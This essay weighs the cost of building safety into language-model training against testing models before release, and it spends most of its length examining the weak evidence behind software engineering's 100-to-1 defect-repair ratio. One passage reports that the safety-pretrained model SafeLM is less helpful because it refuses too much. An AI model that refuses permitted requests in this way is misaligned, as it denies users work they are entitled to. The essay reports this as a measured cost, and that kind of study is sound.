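# Is it cheaper to build safety into AI training than to evaluate for it afterwards?

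## What the claim compares, and what counts as cost

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work on safety at two points. They can change how they train a model so that it never picks up a dangerous skill or a bad habit, or they can test the trained model before release and fix the problems they find. Most do both, but staff and computing power are scarce, so each company has to decide how to divide them between the two.

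Many AI safety researchers would put more of the effort into training, because they expect problems to cost more to fix the later they are found. Software engineers have argued the same about bugs for decades, often saying that a fix after release costs 100 times as much as one at the start of a project. Manufacturers argue something similar about faulty parts. Whether the argument holds for AI depends on what is being compared and which costs are counted, and its advocates are often imprecise about both.

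### How developers make a model, and where defects enter

A safety defect is a behaviour or capability that a model's developer would remove before release if they knew about it. Examples include detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious and a readiness to help with fraud.

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected or synthetic documents. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more of the same word prediction, which developers have used to strengthen reasoning, coding and tool use. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, mainly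 through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and reinforces the better ones. In pre-deployment evaluation, staff and outside experts test the model for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour. After release, the developer can still monitor how people use the model. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a set of Stanford course slides, draws the process as a loop, because what a lab learns from live use feeds into the next round of training.

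Defects can enter at several of these stages, and a developer can look for them at all of them.

| Stage | How a defect can enter | Where a developer can look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Dangerous knowledge or toxic patterns in the text | The text itself, saved copies of the half-trained model, the base model |
| Midtraining | Flawed synthetic documents, loss of earlier safety training | The same tests, before and after the stage |
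| Post-training | Rewards for the wrong behaviour, fine-tuning that wears away refusals | The assistant's answers during training |
| Evaluation | None enters, but tests can miss what is there | Expert attacks on the model, capability tests |
| Release | New tools and new users expose what testing missed | Monitoring, user complaints, incident reports |

The post-training row complicates the case for starting early. Zhao and colleagues note that safety learned in one stage can decline in the next, even when the later training data are harmless and meant only to improve capability. A developer also cannot use pretraining to remove a defect that post-training introduces later.

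The right-hand column matters just as much, because evaluation doesn't have to come last. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 before training on it. They also wrote tests that give a base model the opening of a harmful passage and record whether the model continues it. Both are evaluations done long before there is an assistant to release.

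### What advocates say

An early statement of the claim in AI safety comes from Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They warn that if developers delay attention to safety, unsafe design choices become deeply embedded in the system. They cite the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security, and say decades of patches have not made up for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add that fitting safety features near the end of development costs more money than including them earlier, and is sometimes so impractical that developers release the system without them.

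The support for this is thin. Both papers cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The estimate comes from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense on buying aircraft, and it measures the share of decisions, not their cost. The sentence about higher costs has no citation. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues also caution that safety methods from ordinary software may not carry over to machine learning, since a neural network has no separable modules and a short patch won't rid it of errors. This is a reason to expect late repairs to be hard, but also a reason not to borrow figures from software engineering.

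More recent papers focus on how deeply safety measures change a model. Maini and colleagues conclude, "Safety cannot be bolted on; it must be built in." They argue that later training suppresses what a model absorbed in pretraining without erasing it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) raises the concern that safety added only in post-training stays shallow and fragile. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compare today's models to early nuclear reactors, which relied on external devices to contain weaknesses in their basic design. The review *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a mechanism that could make delay expensive: the parts of an AI pipeline are so tightly coupled that a hidden shortcut in one spreads to the others.

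A version of the argument also appears in the debate about safety cases, the structured arguments a developer makes that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases that rest on a model's good behaviour at deployment, and argues that they should rest on careful decisions throughout its development. This is a point about what counts as proof of safety, and it could be right even if careful development cost more.

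### The factory argument against inspection

An older idea from manufacturing lies behind much of this. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese executives in 1950, told managers to stop depending on inspection and to build quality into the product. A part is already good or bad by the time an inspector picks it up. In *Inspection is too late*, Hunter traces the best-known wording, "You can not inspect quality into a product," to Harold Dodge, whom Deming credited. The FDA, the US drug regulator, applies the same principle to medicines, holding that no amount of testing can make up for a badly designed product or process.

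*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on the European Commission forum Futurium, applies the idea to AI. Its author, who is promoting his own product, describes current AI safety as an inspection regime that cannot keep pace, because testers see a tiny fraction of the prompts users will type.

Deming's advice on inspection was less absolute than the slogan. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives his rule for incoming parts. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing the final product when a bad part gets into it. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing if p is below k₁/k₂ and everything if p is above it.

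Checking every item wasted money in one of Deming's two examples and saved money in the other. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would break even if 1 circuit in 100 were bad. Only 0.015% were bad, so testing them all wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 had a mistake, twice the break-even rate, so the cheapest option was to check every transaction.

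Deming's rule assumes a stable process and a final test that catches every product with a bad part. The cost k₂ therefore includes repairs inside the factory but not injuries to customers. AI developers have no final test that reliable. When a missed defect can hurt people, the case for inspection is stronger than the formula implies.

For some products, prevention does not work well enough. Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that Deming made an exception for integrated circuits, because nobody knew how to build quality into their manufacturing process, and that the best car makers still test every engine. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, worked through several factory cases in which inspecting everything saved money. The aim was always to improve the process until inspection could stop, but in several cases the process never improved enough.

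In this respect, language models look more like integrated circuits than car doors. Developers can make some defects rarer, but nobody knows how to train a model that reliably has none. Evaluation also differs from pulling bad units off a production line, because a developer copies one model to every user and usually sends that model back for more training if it fails a test. Hunter considers this kind of inspection, which gathers data on the process, useful.

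### Three comparisons under one slogan

Suppose that a week before launch, testers find that a model will write working malware for anyone who asks. The delayed issue effect is the claim that a defect costs much more to fix the longer it stays in a system. If it holds here, the same repair would have cost much less six months earlier. Measuring the effect requires comparing the cost of repairing similar defects at different times. The comparison also assumes early discovery, since nobody can repair a problem before finding it. If early repairs do turn out to be much cheaper, that supports testing partly trained models at least as much as cleaning up the training data.

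Preventing defects is different from finding them. To prevent the malware problem, the developer might remove malicious code from the pretraining corpus so that the model never learns the skill. The developer pays for that work whether or not the model would have become dangerous, and pays again for every other defect it tries to prevent. A developer that relies on testing pays for the tests and for repairing only the defects they find. Prevention can therefore cost more, even when each late repair is expensive, if most of the defects it guards against would never have appeared. But if testing misses many defects, prevention can cost less even when repairs cost the same at every stage.

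A lab setting its budget only has to decide whether its next dollar would avoid more harm and repair if spent on training or on evaluation. It already does some of each, and the average return on its past spending is a poor guide to what the next dollar will achieve. A lab that has filtered its data three times may gain little from a fourth pass, while one that has never tested its model as an agent with real tools may learn a great deal from a week of doing so.

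These comparisons are easy to confuse because many papers use "post-hoc" to mean late training. Maini and colleagues use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model using people's ratings of answers, and for two related methods. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write that most production systems still rely on "post-hoc alignment", by which they mean the same family of techniques. These methods are all training rather than evaluation, because they change the model's weights.

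In one experiment, Maini and colleagues marked harmful passages with a special warning tag during pretraining, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the tag only in fine-tuning. After both models were trained further on mathematics, the first complied with harmful requests much less often. This is evidence about when in training to introduce a safety measure. Both models had safety training and were given the same tests, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether introducing the measure earlier reduces the amount of evaluation needed.

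The Futurium post makes the opposite mistake by counting RLHF as a form of inspection, alongside expert attacks on the model and test suites. A reader who accepts that label will take every result in which pretraining beats fine-tuning as evidence against testing. Aydin and colleagues criticize late training as strongly as anyone, but they concede that early alignment may not be enough alone and that early and late methods can compensate for each other's flaws.

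### Four kinds of cost

Quality engineers already have a way to classify these costs. Basu (2023), in *The Green Six Sigma Handbook*, credits Feigenbaum with dividing the cost of quality into four categories in 1956: prevention, appraisal, internal failure and external failure. *Cost of Quality*, from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), classes a failure as internal if the defect is found before the product reaches the customer, and external if it is found afterwards. The same categories apply to AI with small changes of name.

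Prevention cost is what a developer spends to keep a defect from arising. Maini and colleagues filtered a corpus of 600 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Zhao and colleagues used about 200 million tokens of midtraining data, one five-hundredth of the amount Maini and colleagues generated, but they also paid for a larger model to judge each document and reasoning example. Converting these token counts into dollars requires assumptions about model size and hardware.

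Lost usefulness also counts as a cost of prevention. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses it as part of a "safety tax", along with the trouble of implementing a new method. This loss is easy to undercount. Maini and colleagues report in their introduction that their model, SafeLM, is modestly less helpful because it refuses too much, but they find no such loss in their results section. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM as a teacher for an ordinary model of similar size, which stayed substantially more useful than SafeLM. The paper also notes that a developer has to pay for safety pretraining again with each new model, so it looks for a way to transfer the benefit to other models.

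Evaluation cost is what a developer spends looking for defects, whether or not it finds any. It includes testers' pay, computing time and launch delays while waiting for results. Repair cost is what the developer spends removing a defect it has found, including retraining, retesting and further delay. Harm cost is the damage done by an escaped defect, whoever suffers it. An escaped defect is one that evaluation missed and that reached users.

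Together they give the total:

C = P + E + n·c·r + n(1−c)·h

Here P is the cost of prevention, E is the cost of evaluation, n is the number of defects that get into the model, and c is the share of them that evaluation catches. Each caught defect costs r to repair, and each missed one does harm worth h. In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, the model has ten defects and evaluation catches 70% of them.

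| Cost | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | P | 2.0 |
| Evaluation | E | 3.0 |
| Repair | 10 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Harm | 10 × 0.3 × 4 | 12.0 |
| Total | | 20.5 |

The three escaped defects account for 59% of the total and the seven repairs for 17%. The delayed issue effect concerns r, so in this example even free repairs would lower the total by only 17%, to 17. With these values of r and h, harm outweighs repair until evaluation catches eight defects in nine.

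The result would be different if the only way to repair a defect were to repeat pretraining, because r could then run to many millions and far exceed the other terms. The developer may decide not to repair the defect at all, which is the outcome Hendrycks and Mazeika fear when a late safety feature proves impractical. The defect then does its full harm even though evaluation caught it. The identity assumes that the developer repairs every defect it catches, so a defect left in place has to be counted at h instead of r.

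It also uses a single average h, which hides the difference between an embarrassing answer and a disaster. Nobody observes c directly, because a developer learns about escaped defects only when they surface. There is also no separate term for safeguards around a released model, which lower h but take resources. Stamos reports that OpenAI devotes up to 16% of the computing power that runs its models to a safety model that enforces its policies.

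Some evidence on how these costs are related comes from ordinary industry. According to Quality Magazine, Sower and his coauthors surveyed quality managers for a 2007 paper and found that organisations that spent more on prevention had lower failure costs both before and after delivery. Those that spent more on appraisal also had lower failure costs after delivery. The survey can't show what caused these differences, but it doesn't support the idea that inspection wastes money. Only about a third of the organisations tracked these costs systematically.

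A lab's accounts may not include the full cost of escaped defects, the largest term in the example. If the lab bears a quarter of the harm, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, then h is 1 in its books and its total is 11.5 million. Escaped defects cost it 3 million, less than the 3.5 million it spends on repairs. Users and people who never used the product bear the other 9 million.

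## Boehm's curve and the sources behind the figure of 100 to 1

The delayed issue effect concerns the cost of repair, and its best-known number comes from software. The claim that a fix after release costs 100 times as much as an early one goes back largely to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who worked for the defence contractor TRW. He reported rising repair costs in a 1976 paper and drew them as a curve in his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. The horizontal axis shows the phases of a large project in the order contractors then worked through them: requirements (deciding what the software must do), design, coding, testing and operation. The vertical axis shows the relative cost of fixing a defect in each phase, which climbs steeply. A dashed line for small projects rises much less.

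The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier mistakes. McConnell (2001) argued in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence in a requirements document can force changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin put this as a multiplication in a mailing-list post, *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018). Suppose one change in requirements forces X changes in design, each of those forces Y changes in code, and each of those forces Z changes in tests. A late fix then involves X × Y × Z changes to tests alone. Ladkin suggests treating the three factors as equal and gives Boehm's estimate as 4.6, which makes the product about 97, close to the 100 to 1 ratio. If each factor were 1.7, the product would be only about 5. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how far a typical mistake spreads, and Ladkin admits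 that nobody knows the real values of X, Y and Z. Some mistakes don't spread at all. If a routine adds up a list of numbers wrongly, a programmer can often correct it years later without changing anything else.

### Four companies in the 1970s

In *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind the effect before testing it on 171 newer projects. Nearly every citation they followed led to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work. The book drew on four sources from 1976 and 1977, about large systems at IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. None of the individual data points are available. For GTE and TRW, it is also unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money, which could include travel and materials.

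The IBM source is a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan on code inspections, in which programmers read through each other's work. Graham Lee, a programmer who had reprinted a table of rising repair costs in his own book, later checked the references behind it and published *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*. Fagan measured the time saved by inspections, but Lee found that the paper's factor of 10 to 100 was an anecdote about the old way of working. Fagan's programmers also wrote all their code before trying to compile any of it, so even a missing comma, which a modern editor flags at once, was a defect that somebody had to find and rework.

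Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) still put it first but added the word "often": finding and fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design. For small, noncritical systems they put the ratio nearer 5 to 1. They also reported that good architecture can lower the ratio considerably on large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules, and gave a million-line missile defence system as an example. According to Menzies and colleagues, design changes on that project took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, and the cost of fixes rose only slowly through the coding and testing phases.

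The 2001 wording also combines the costs of *finding and fixing*, which correspond to evaluation cost and repair cost in the terms used for AI above. A reader therefore can't tell which of them grows.

Further down their list, Boehm and Basili make a comparison that is more useful to someone setting a budget, because it covers a product's whole life. It comes from Cocomo II, a cost-estimation model that Boehm helped to develop. Highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to develop than software of low dependability. Maintaining the low-dependability version then costs 50% more than developing it did, while maintaining the dependable one costs 15% less than its development. Boehm and Basili weight development at 30% and maintenance at 70%. If developing the cheap version costs 1 unit, the totals are:

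- low dependability: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35
- high dependability: 1.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 1.34

On these figures, the extra care costs about as much as it saves in maintenance. The gain is large only when the harm from defects in use is also counted. Boehm and Basili estimate that low dependability roughly triples the total cost of ownership for software such as a commercial billing system, where lost work, lost sales and lawsuits cost about as much as building and maintaining the software.

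They also say that a company that pays for code reviews and two kinds of disciplined programming may be "paying for the same defects to be removed three times", and that their data can't show how much testing those investments would allow it to skip. An AI lab deciding between training and evaluation similarly needs to know how much evaluation its safety training would allow it to skip.

### The IBM institute

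Many articles cite a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" for the claim that errors cost more to fix the later they are found. The relative costs usually quoted are 1 for an error found during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Laurent Bossavit, a former programmer who collects the field's folklore in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, traced this citation back to its source in an online note called *Rubric*.

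The ratios come from a best-selling textbook by Roger Pressman, who cited "course notes" from 1981. Bossavit found that the institute was an internal training programme for IBM employees. An instructor there may have taken the numbers from somewhere else. Any project data behind them date from 1981 or earlier and could be as old as 1967.

Later writers made the source sound more solid. In a second *Rubric* note, Bossavit describes a 2003 article that called the course notes a "monograph" and left out Pressman. By 2006 a writer on a quality-management website stated that the institute "has reported" the figures. He also described a fix after release as up to 100 times more expensive than one in the maintenance phase, which makes no sense because maintenance happens after release. Bossavit found the same wording on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly works, evidently copied without anyone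 checking that it made sense.

The newsletter Computer Things (2021) says that, as far as anybody knows, the chart is completely made up. Bossavit's finding is narrower: the institute existed and taught courses, but nobody has produced any measurements behind the numbers.

### A chart turned around

Bossavit found a different kind of error in citations of Robert Grady, who had studied software defects at Hewlett-Packard. In *Diseased disciplines*, Bossavit reports that Grady's own chart covers only defects found after release and compares their costs by when they were created. Defects dating from the specifications cost the most. Authors citing Grady's 1999 conference presentation usually print a different bar chart, in which mistakes in requirements cost more the later they are discovered.

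The two charts are consistent. Grady's also fits the delayed issue effect, because its bars compare the cost of a fix after release with the cost of a fix soon after the mistake, and a specification error has had the longest time to spread. But Bossavit believes that the presentation summarised a study Grady had published in 1989, where Grady wrote that it "didn't accurately record the engineering times to fix the defects". Grady had used average times from other studies instead, so anyone who cites his chart as independent confirmation may be counting those studies twice.

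Lee found similar double counting when he tried to rebuild the table he had reprinted. The table came from McConnell's handbook *Code Complete*, where an architecture defect that costs $1,000 to fix right away can cost $15,000 during system testing. One of McConnell's references was an article by Leffingwell, who wrote that later studies had confirmed the results from GTE, TRW and IBM. As evidence he cited a paper by Boehm and Papaccio, which took its numbers from the same three companies. A paper on IBM's website contains the same passage.

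Only one of the references Lee could obtain, a 1998 Hughes Aircraft report covering tens of thousands of defects, had data he could use. The table he built from it looked nothing like McConnell's. Costs rose and fell across the phases, and in almost every row a fix cost more in system testing than in maintenance. Even when staff fixed defects in the same phase they found them, each fix took 0.36 days in requirements analysis and 2.00 days in functional testing, more than five times as long.

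Lee had to guess how some of the phases matched up, and the report's tables partly overlap on the page. He read the tables as showing when staff found and fixed each defect, while Menzies and colleagues read them as showing when each defect entered the system and when staff removed it. Menzies and colleagues still concluded, much as Lee did, that repair costs need not rise exponentially or even steadily.

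### NASA's estimates for spacecraft

The largest ratios come from a NASA conference paper, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004). It estimates the cost of correcting a requirements error in a system of hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite.

| Phase in which the error is found | Cost relative to the requirements phase |
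| --- | --- |
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Manufacturing or build | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The top of the last range is over 50 times the bottom. Stecklein and colleagues used three costing methods, one of which worked from a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues nevertheless count the paper among nine sources with real project data, and describe it as covering five NASA projects. But Derek Jones, who analyses software engineering data, called the paper's numbers "mostly just made-up example data" in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Sherwood (2018), in *Another question*. He had followed all the paper's references and said that they disappeared "into the mists of time".

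A guide from IfSE, a British professional body for systems engineers, cites the same paper but omits all of this uncertainty. It states that an error costing $1 to fix at the requirements stage will cost $250 in operation, and it bases the financial case for systems engineering on preventing such errors.

### Evidence on both sides

Some independent reports show steep increases. In 2002 Shull and colleagues reviewed the literature and held online workshops with industry experts. Participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that, on large projects, defects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early in development. Menzies and colleagues could not confirm either ratio because the participants supplied no raw data. Lee, citing the same review, gives the Toshiba ratio as 135.

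The same review reports that certain noncritical defects at NASA's Johnson Space Center took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it, an increase of only 25%. Shull and colleagues concluded that 100 to 1 was a usable rule of thumb for severe defects, but only where a project has a clear release date. The rule is therefore less useful for teams that release new versions continually, because they have no sharp line between early and late.

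Other estimates lie in between. *Programming During RE* (Berry, 2022), a set of lecture slides that recommends finding errors early, lists a 2016 study by Langenfeld with a highest ratio of 6.7 and a 2017 study by Hamill with a mean of 24. The same slide still includes Pressman's figures from the IBM institute.

In one data set with individual repair times, repair time rises slowly as detection is delayed. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), on his blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones plotted 7,000 defects from a safety-critical software project. He fitted a curve in which repair time grows with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and detecting it. On that curve, a defect found after four phases takes twice as long to fix as one found after one. The project's staff recorded every mistake, including many that took less than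 five minutes to fix. Other teams would have fixed those without recording them, so their figures would probably look different.

Differences in severity could explain much of the disagreement. The ratios above 100 are for severe defects on large projects, while the flat result is for noncritical ones. If severity is the explanation, an average over all defects is a poor estimate of the cost of fixing the few that matter most.

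### How constant repairs can look a hundred times dearer

The cost per defect can also rise even when repair time stays the same. Suppose a round of testing takes 100 hours however many defects it finds. If it finds 50, detection takes an average of 2 hours per defect. If a later round of the same length finds only 5, the average is 20 hours, ten times as much.

The software consultant Capers Jones built a fuller example in *Software Quality Metrics* (2012). He assumed that every stage of testing needs $2,000 of staff time to write and run the tests, and that every repair takes 5 hours and costs $378.75.

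| Stage of testing | Defects found | Writing and running tests | Repairs | Cost per defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | 50 | $2,000 | $18,938 | $419 |
| Function | 20 | $2,000 | $7,575 | $479 |
| Regression | 10 | $2,000 | $3,788 | $579 |
| Performance | 5 | $2,000 | $1,894 | $779 |
| System | 3 | $2,000 | $1,136 | $1,045 |
| Acceptance | 1 | $2,000 | $379 | $2,379 |

If F is the fixed cost of a stage, n the number of defects it finds and r the cost of one repair, then the cost per defect is F/n + r, which rises as n falls even though F and r stay the same. This is why the last defect in the table appears almost six times as expensive as each of the first fifty.

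With these values of F and r, a stage that finds at least one defect can look at most 6.3 times as expensive as another, which is still far below 100. The fixed costs after release can be much larger, though. Capers Jones gives the example of a modest commercial product whose support team costs $15,000 a month even if the product has no defects. If users report one bug in the first three months and an accountant charges the team's entire cost for that period to it, that bug costs $45,379, or 108 times as much as one found in unit testing, even though the repair still takes five hours.

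The example shows that a steep curve can arise without any delayed issue effect, but not that Boehm's curve arose that way. The constant five hours are an assumption, and Capers Jones offers no data with his remark that real repair times vary little from start to finish, "with some exceptions". A reviewer of his book *The Economics of Software Quality* for the programmers' association ACCU accepted that repair costs are flat for coding defects, but not for every kind of defect.

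Fixed costs still belong in the total. Capers Jones warns that preparing and running tests can take more than half of all spending on quality, so a company that ignored them would misjudge what quality costs. But these costs should be counted under evaluation, not added to the cost of a repair. An AI lab could easily confuse the two. If its testers attack a model for a month and find one flaw, charging all their salaries to that flaw makes it look very expensive, even if the repair takes an afternoon. This accounting also makes testing look least worthwhile when the model has the fewest flaws.

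### Why the effect may still be real

The curve could still be true despite the poor evidence for it, and some engineers who accept the criticism still believe in the effect. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Big claims and duff data* described a telecoms company where a code-checking tool found an error that testing had missed. The company's accountants estimated that fixing it after deployment would have cost £6.3 million. This is a single case, and the company never paid that cost, but the estimate shows how expensive a late repair can be.

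Ladkin agrees with Bossavit that nobody has proved the claim. He defends it as a rule of thumb because managers have to decide with whatever information they have, and he thinks the true multiplier is unlikely to be either 1 or 100,000. Ratios of 5 and 100 both fit that description, but they would justify very different budgets.

Some evidence also suggests that the bugs that take longest to fix tend to be mistakes in design. Computer Things cites work by Dewayne Perry, who found that bugs taking six days or more to fix included features that interfered with one another and poor performance across a whole system. Engineers can catch many such problems more easily in planning than in finished code. This supports careful early design, but it doesn't show that delay made the bugs harder to fix, since they may have been hard to fix from the start. Similarly, a commenter on *Diseased disciplines*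 says that bugs that stay hidden for a long time tend to be in complicated code, where any repair is slow.

The case is stronger for hardware. Albin's *The Cost of SoC Bugs* examined the chip industry's belief that a bug costs ten times more at each successive stage of design. He found no public studies to support it, and concluded that the ratios came from software data from the era of punch cards. He still thought the upward trend resembled what happens on real projects. Each step in making a chip depends on the one before, and specialised teams at different sites often do the work, so a late fix can mean several rounds of new deliveries and tests. He recommended that companies measure their own costs of detecting, isolating and fixing bugs instead of using a generic curve. Such data once led to the reversal of a multi-million-dollar decision about a debugging tool.

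Finding problems early also costs money. Derek Jones points out on Shape of Code that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try a working program, and that some coding mistakes only show up when engineers put the parts together. Looking for those mistakes earlier could cost more than waiting.

In the 2018 mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones suggested that the cost of a fix depends mostly on the setting. If code is cheap to run, it is usually cheap to fix. Fixes are expensive when engineers need costly hardware to make them, and more so when customers already have thousands of the devices. Large language models partly fit both the cheap and the expensive case. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, much as it would update a website. If it has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies that people have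 downloaded. In either case, a fix that requires repeating pretraining uses some of the most expensive hardware in the industry.

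## The test on 171 software projects

Engineers believe firmly in the delayed issue effect despite its poor sources. Menzies and colleagues asked 16 professional programmers whether requirements errors cost the most to fix in production and the least early in development. Their median agreement was 5 on a five-point scale, and they rated this rule of thumb above the ten others in the survey. Thirty researchers from the programme committees of two software engineering conferences gave a median of 4 both to this claim and to the general claim that errors cost more to fix the longer they stay in a system. Both samples are small, but textbooks also teach the effect. Greg Wilson, who reviewed Menzies and colleagues' paper in 2021, had taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years and found the same theory in all four undergraduate textbooks he still owned.

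Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 projects completed between 2006 and 2014, and found no evidence of the effect. Their data are strong evidence against anything close to a 100 to 1 ratio before release in projects of this kind, but much weaker evidence against a moderate rise.

### How the teams measured repairs

The projects came from 45 organisations in six countries and included banking systems, web portals, medical devices and design tools. All used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method that the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed for planning and tracking work. Developers timed their work with a stopwatch tool and subtracted interruptions. Keeping records of hours, tasks and defects took less than 3% of their time. For each defect they recorded the phase in which it arose, the phase in which they removed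 it and the minutes they spent on it. Typos counted as defects if somebody found them in a later review, but not if the programmer corrected them while writing. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

The SEI's database held 47,376 defect logs from 212 projects. Menzies and colleagues dropped 41 projects with fewer than 30 defects each, which should leave at least 46,000 logs. A summary table in the paper doesn't quite match this, because its average of 324 defects per project implies a total of about 55,000.

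To get the time per defect, they divided all the time a team spent on a task by the number of defects it found:

time per defect = total time for the task ÷ defects found in the task

For example, if three people review a design for 30 minutes and find six defects, the review takes 90 minutes of work and each defect counts as 15 minutes. Developers had also logged estimates of the time spent on each defect, but those estimates left out meetings and running tests.

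This is the same calculation that makes repairs seem to take more effort when a long test finds few defects, even if the effort per repair is constant. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which should have made late defects look harder to fix and so helped the delayed issue effect to appear. But the method can also hide growth in repair effort, because a long review meeting adds to the apparent effort of fixing every defect found early.

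The researchers defined the effect strictly. A late repair had to be "very much more" difficult, meaning that it took longer than the repairs in all earlier phases combined. If a repair took 10 minutes in design and 12 in coding, it would have to take more than 22 in testing. Repair times that doubled at every phase would meet this definition, but times that grew by 50% would fail it from the third phase on, even though a repair in the eighth phase would take about 17 times as long as one in the first.

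The statistical test was less strict than the definition. It compared the repair times of defects that arose in the same phase but were removed in different ones. A difference counted only if it was significant at the 99% level and a defect from the slower group had at least a 60% chance of taking longer to repair than one from the faster group.

### What the records showed

The table gives the median number of minutes per defect. Unit tests check one piece of code, integration tests check several pieces together, system tests check the whole product, and acceptance tests involve its users. The paper reports figures only for groups of at least 30 defects, and a dash means it reports none.

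| Where the defect arose | First check | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

The only increase that stood out statistically was for planning defects, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 in unit testing. Slower repairs followed much the same pattern. The 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten repairs were finished, rose from 42 minutes at review to 126 in system testing for requirements defects, and from 35 minutes at review to 60 in acceptance testing for coding defects.

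Some of the other increases may be real too, but repair times varied so widely that moderate growth would be hard to detect. For requirements defects in system testing, the median was 24 minutes, but the middle half of repair times spanned 108 minutes. With that much variation, a doubling can easily go undetected in a group of a few dozen defects.

In all four groups with a figure for integration testing, the median time was 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as for the first check. For system testing in the same groups, it was 1.1 to 1.8 times as long. Menzies and colleagues tested each group separately, so their method could miss a small rise that all the groups shared. They also looked for the effect in subsets of similar projects, but the largest subset had only 17 projects and the results were too noisy to use.

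### A steeper rise in the same repository

A later SEI report, *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (Nichols, McHale and colleagues, 2018), shows much more growth. It covers 35 TSP projects at three organisations. William Nichols also co-wrote the 171-project study. This time the report gave the average time developers logged for finding and fixing each defect, excluding the rest of the review or test.

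| Organisation and origin of defect | Minutes at author's own review | Minutes in unit test | Minutes in system test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (avionics), design | 6.1 | 37.2 | – |
| A (avionics), coding | 4.9 | 21.4 | – |
| B (business software), design | 5.8 | 28.4 | 56.0 |
| B (business software), coding | 4.3 | 10.9 | 36.5 |

A repair took between 2.5 and 6 times as long at unit testing as at review. A repair at system testing in organisation B took between 8 and 10 times as long as at review, though those two averages come from only 20 and 27 defects.

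Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they counted. The 2018 figures leave out the fixed time needed to hold a review, which makes early repairs look quicker. The other difference is between medians and averages. At organisation B, the median defect in unit testing took 5.5 minutes to fix, but the average was 18.3 minutes because a few repairs took hours, and one took nearly eleven hours. The median describes a typical defect well, but a manager planning for all the repairs needs the average, since the total repair time is the average multiplied by the number of defects. The two studies also cover different projects, so we can't tell from their figures how much each of these choices matters.

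Averages can also mislead when they rest on very few defects. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) lists a repair at organisation A as taking 0.09 hours in code review and 3.94 hours in system testing. This ratio of 44 to 1 is weak support for the old curve because, according to the counts in the 2018 report, the system testing figure comes from a single defect. That defect arose during unit testing, so nobody could have found it in the code review.

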